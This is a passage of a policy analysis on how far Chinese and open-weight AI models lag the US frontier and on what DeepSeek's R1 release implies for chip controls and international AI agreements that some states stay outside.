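Epoch AI's estimate measures something different, because open models and Chinese models are not the same group. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open but American, and Alibaba now keeps its flagship model private. The lag of Chinese models is relevant to the claim that chip controls can keep near-frontier training inside the coalition, while the lag of open models is relevant to how long the coalition can keep an ability from the public. The figure from Britain's AI Security Institute covers a single field, and a model may do better or worse in that field than it does overall.

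All these estimates also depend on which American models are counted. CAISI's trend covers only publicly released ones. Heim and Huang pointed out in 2025 that American companies kept some of their best work private, and Anthropic has since limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The lag would be longer if the estimates included models that American companies have not released publicly.

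The figures don't clearly show that the lag has grown since the controls tightened. CAISI found that the US has tended to lead China by roughly eight months, which is within the range Amodei gave for V3. R1 came only four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, so starting from R1 would make the lag appear to have grown. But R1 was strongest on reasoning tests, where a new, cheap method had just made fast progress possible. CAISI's later comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 suggests a shorter lag than V4's.

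A steady lag counts somewhat against the expectation that the controls would have a growing effect by now, but does not refute it. If the leading models start to improve faster, a constant eight-month lag becomes a larger gap in ability. The lag also does not show that the controls backfired, since Chinese models have not overtaken American ones.

### What else affects the lag

The controls on China have varied since 2023. The eight-month lag may be shorter than a fully enforced ban would produce, because legally sold H20s, any H200s sold under the looser 2026 policy, smuggled chips and the Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly used would all tend to reduce it.

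Distillation would also shorten the lag behind American releases, because it lets a developer follow them closely with fewer chips. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's allegations of distillation are right, a short lag is weaker evidence of Chinese computing power than it seems, and stricter chip controls would do little to prevent distillation. Published methods have a similar effect, but they help developers in both countries.

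Other factors would lengthen the lag even without US controls. Chinese developers may have less money for training, or less suitable data, as Liang's remark about data efficiency suggests. Comparing the lag with the one before October 2022 could help separate the effects of these factors from those of the controls. But reasoning models did not exist then, and most of the tests CAISI uses are newer.

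Heim and Huang wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek also had access to foreign cloud providers. The United States did not limit large rentals until November 2026, so developers trained every model discussed here while they could still legally rent restricted chips abroad.

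## What the case shows about agreements that some developers stay outside

Chip controls let a group of states constrain developers who have not agreed to any limits. Several proposals for international agreements on dangerous AI depend on the same power. States that promise not to build or release certain models need a way to deal with a developer whose government has made no such promise. DeepSeek was in roughly that position when it openly released R1.

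### The argument in steps

The argument from R1 to broad agreements runs as follows:

1. Some states agree to restrict models they consider dangerous.
2. A developer in a state outside the agreement trains such a model.
3. The developer publishes the weights.
4. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, including people inside the member states.
5. The agreement therefore cannot keep the model from the public unless it covers every state whose developers could train and publish one, or unless rules on use apply wherever people can run it.

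R1 is real evidence for some of these steps and only an illustration of others:

| Step | What happened with R1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| States restrict dangerous models | The US restricted chips; OpenAI kept o1's weights private by its own choice | illustrated |
| An outsider trains one | DeepSeek trained a near-frontier model, but nobody showed that it was dangerous | demonstrated for ability, illustrated for danger |
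| The outsider publishes it | DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence | demonstrated |
| People in member states run it | Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 within ten days | demonstrated |
| The agreement must cover all capable states, or use everywhere | No agreement existed to put this to the test | illustrated |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, supports the inference that people can use a model once it is published. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

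One release cannot show that developers outside an agreement will usually publish their models. ChinaTalk attributes the openness of Chinese companies to their position as fast followers, who won trust and users abroad by giving up revenue. That incentive might weaken under a real agreement. If the members withheld a capability, an outsider that developed it would have the only version on the market and could charge for it. The capability would still be available, but through a hosted service that the outsider could filter or shut down.

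### Earlier proposals and their reliance on chips

Two proposals from before R1's release offered states reasons to join an agreement and tried to limit what outsiders could do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether each state held its developers to minimum safety standards. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. The organisation could make enforcing both measures a condition of certification.

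An import ban applies to goods that cross a border. A company in a member state that downloads a free model for use in its own office imports no goods, and DeepSeek had no sales to lose from such copies. A ban could have put pressure on the Chinese government by hurting other Chinese exporters, but it would not have stopped anyone from running R1.

Trager and colleagues partly foresaw the problem. They wrote that a trained model is hard to contain because using it takes much less computing power than training it, and that states might have to regulate use as well. In a footnote, they added that better algorithms might let developers build harmful systems on older chips. When their proposal appeared, Nvidia could still legally sell H800s in China.

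O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, relied even more on chips. He proposed that the US and its democratic allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other members, and keep dangerous models from non-members. He compared AI chips to highly enriched uranium and wrote that the power to deny them to other states "undergirds the whole agreement". He conceded that China could seriously weaken the plan by building its own chip industry and staying outside.

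R1 showed that the plan could run into problems even before China had competitive chips of its own, because DeepSeek already had enough American ones. The comparison with uranium also stops holding once a developer publishes a model, because anyone can then copy the weights at almost no cost, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium.

Open weights also make membership less attractive. O'Keefe suggested offering members subsidised access to frontier models and help adapting them to local needs. A government that can download a good model for free has less reason to accept safety rules in exchange for access to a slightly better one.

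### Proposals since R1

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, drafted a much broader agreement. They wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) that a halt to dangerous AI development "must extend to all countries". They estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the US paused alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the US and China stopped together.

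The plan by Scher and colleagues starts with the US and China and uses sanctions, chip controls and, if necessary, stronger measures against states that refuse to join. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. They estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would have prohibited that run.

The proposal would also restrict research on better training methods. Without that restriction, a limit on training compute would soon permit the models it was meant to prevent. The proposal cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as R1 would need only about 1.3 × 10^24 operations a year later, and would fit under the limit about three months after that.

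The draft does much less about models that people can already download. It would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s are enough to run the full R1, so a company could keep using it without monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, states must control its use too, and that this would take more invasive measures.

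In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asked what members should do if an outsider starts to catch up. He imagined an agreement among the NATO states and China to limit the computing power of training runs, and recommended letting a member withdraw after four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct, so members who saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead.

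R1 suggests that members of an agreement might get less warning. DeepSeek already had its chips, and V3's main training took under two months. A run at Finke's limit would be far larger than V3's and might well need a new data centre. But an outsider with spare chips could finish a smaller run before the notice period for withdrawal ended. Withdrawal also wouldn't take back weights the outsider had published.

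### Rules that reach use

If some capable states refuse to join an agreement, its members can still try to control which models people run. In July 2026, possible US restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models prompted a letter from the Little Tech Association and a separate joint statement on open weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the possibility of such restrictions as a warning to countries that depend on foreign AI. It advises them to keep their own lawfully obtained copies of open weights, and the hardware to run them, in case a government cuts off the usual source. If many countries did so, a later agreement would have to deal with government stockpiles as well as private copies.

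*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that restrictions will push users who have no approved alternative towards offshore providers and illegal suppliers. Authorities would then know less about who was using which model. This prediction probably applies better to the distilled models, which run on gaming computers, than to the full R1.

### How many states would have to join

If China had belonged to a working agreement in January 2025, it could have ordered DeepSeek not to publish R1, so one more member might have been enough to stop the release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that only a few countries have the computing power, energy and skilled people to train frontier models. If so, an agreement needs only those countries to join, rather than all of the nearly 200 in the world.

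The number of capable states depends on what the agreement tries to prevent. If a model is dangerous only when it is close to the frontier, the list may stay short, because the leaders keep making it more expensive to stay close. But the list grows every year if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. If the compute needed keeps falling threefold each year, V3's training compute would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. About 76 H800s could then train it in the same two months that DeepSeek needed with 2,048. Almost any government could afford that many chips, though it would also need good data and engineers.

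Trager and colleagues reproduced a count of significant machine-learning systems by country, which hints at who might come next. Ten countries produced at least one such system in 2022. The US had 16, the UK eight and China three, while Canada, Germany, France, India, Israel, Russia and Singapore had one or two each. Many of these systems were far from the frontier, so the count shows which countries had expertise but doesn't establish which could have trained a model like R1.

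Some states might also attract developers by staying outside. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares such a "compute haven" to a tax haven and expects states with safety rules not to tolerate one. They would have some leverage, since many steps in making advanced chips each depend on a single company. But the same paper acknowledges that denying chips to outsiders encourages them to smuggle chips, build their own and find methods that need less computing power. DeepSeek had already made progress on such methods.

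### Whether members could have stopped DeepSeek with chips

A defender of O'Keefe's plan can reply that DeepSeek relied on American H800 chips, which a better export rule in 2022 would have covered. R1 is therefore poor evidence that limits on chip supply can never constrain developers who stay outside an agreement.

But an agreement that starts today would face the same difficulty as the 2023 rule, on a larger scale, because those who might stay outside it already own chips and members can refuse only new sales. Scher and colleagues propose to find existing chips through intelligence work, power-use data and inspections. They insist on this because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, however small their share of the world's total. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were a tiny share, and inspectors could not have entered its data centre without China's consent.

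### Whether the outsider's own government would act

DeepSeek chose to publish R1, and the Chinese government could have regulated that choice. China's draft export rules would let the government regulate the release of some future models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

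This weakens the claim that an outsider's models will inevitably spread, but it supports the case for including the outsider. Other states would depend on China's decisions about releases, which it would make in its own interest. It might allow a release that they considered dangerous, or block a harmless one to protect Chinese companies. An agreement that included China would give other states some say in which releases it allowed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the EU, the US, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standards for open-weight models.

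A developer may also hold back a model without being ordered to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai in November, recommends suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line" for risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, it also recommends treating such a model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

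Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is an example of such restraint. The company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Yet Anthropic found the model's hacking ability close to that of Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Z.ai's process delayed the release but did not lead the company to keep access restricted, as Anthropic had.

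### Reach without proof of harm

No study has shown that R1 made anyone more capable of causing serious harm. Ball wrote at the time that neither R1 nor o1 could do anything truly dangerous, such as run large cyberattacks on its own. R1's release therefore shows how far a published model can spread, but not what damage a dangerous one would do.

Copying a dangerous model would work the same way as copying R1, because a download site handles both as large files. But its developer might hesitate to publish it, Microsoft and Amazon might refuse to host it, and governments might act within days. None of them had a reason to act this way with R1, so its quick spread may overstate how easily a model known to be dangerous would reach ordinary customers. R1's spread is weaker evidence about determined attackers, who need only one surviving copy.

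A first release can also lower the standard for later ones. Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier because these add little risk. After one outsider releases a model with a dangerous ability, every other developer can argue that its own model adds almost no risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these small additions can add up to a large increase in total risk.

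### How long a restriction can delay access

Suppose that the members of an agreement develop a dangerous capability and decide to withhold it from the public for 12 months. An outsider works independently, reaches the same capability after a lag, and publishes the weights at once. The public then has to wait for whichever comes first:

delay = the smaller of the withholding period and the outsider's lag

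If open-weight models lag by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a 12-month restriction delays general access by four months. If the lag is eight months, as CAISI measured for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the delay is eight months. Extending the restriction to 24 months would not lengthen the delay in either case, but slowing a developer outside the agreement by a month would lengthen it by a month.

These are upper limits, because a second outsider might be faster, or a thief might steal and post the members' weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

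Even a four-month lead may be useful, because members could give the model to security teams first, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. An agreement to stop training is riskier for its members than one to withhold finished models. If members stopped for 12 months and an outsider four months behind kept its usual pace, the outsider would end the year eight months ahead.

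The result changes if the outsider has been keeping up by distilling the members' models. While the members withhold a model, the outsider has no outputs to copy:

| How the outsider works | It matches the members after | The public can use the capability after |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with a 4-month lag | 4 months | 4 months |
| Independently, with an 8-month lag | 8 months | 8 months |
| Needs 4 months with the members' outputs and 8 without | 8 months | 8 months |
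| Can only copy, and needs 4 months after the members' release | 16 months | 12 months from the members' hosted service, 16 as open weights |

An outside developer that copies members' models to save time falls further behind as soon as members withhold their outputs, and one that can only copy cannot shorten the restriction at all. The published lags may therefore understate how far behind outsiders would be under such an agreement, because American companies were selling access to most of the models that Chinese developers were catching up with. To get this longer lag, members would also have to make sure that none of their approved customers passed outputs on.

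R1 looks more like the independent cases. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and, if DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions. But OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, so DeepSeek's engineers knew the approach was worth pursuing. Members that withheld a capability without revealing that it existed might gain some extra time, though they would then find it hard to explain to other states what the agreement was for.
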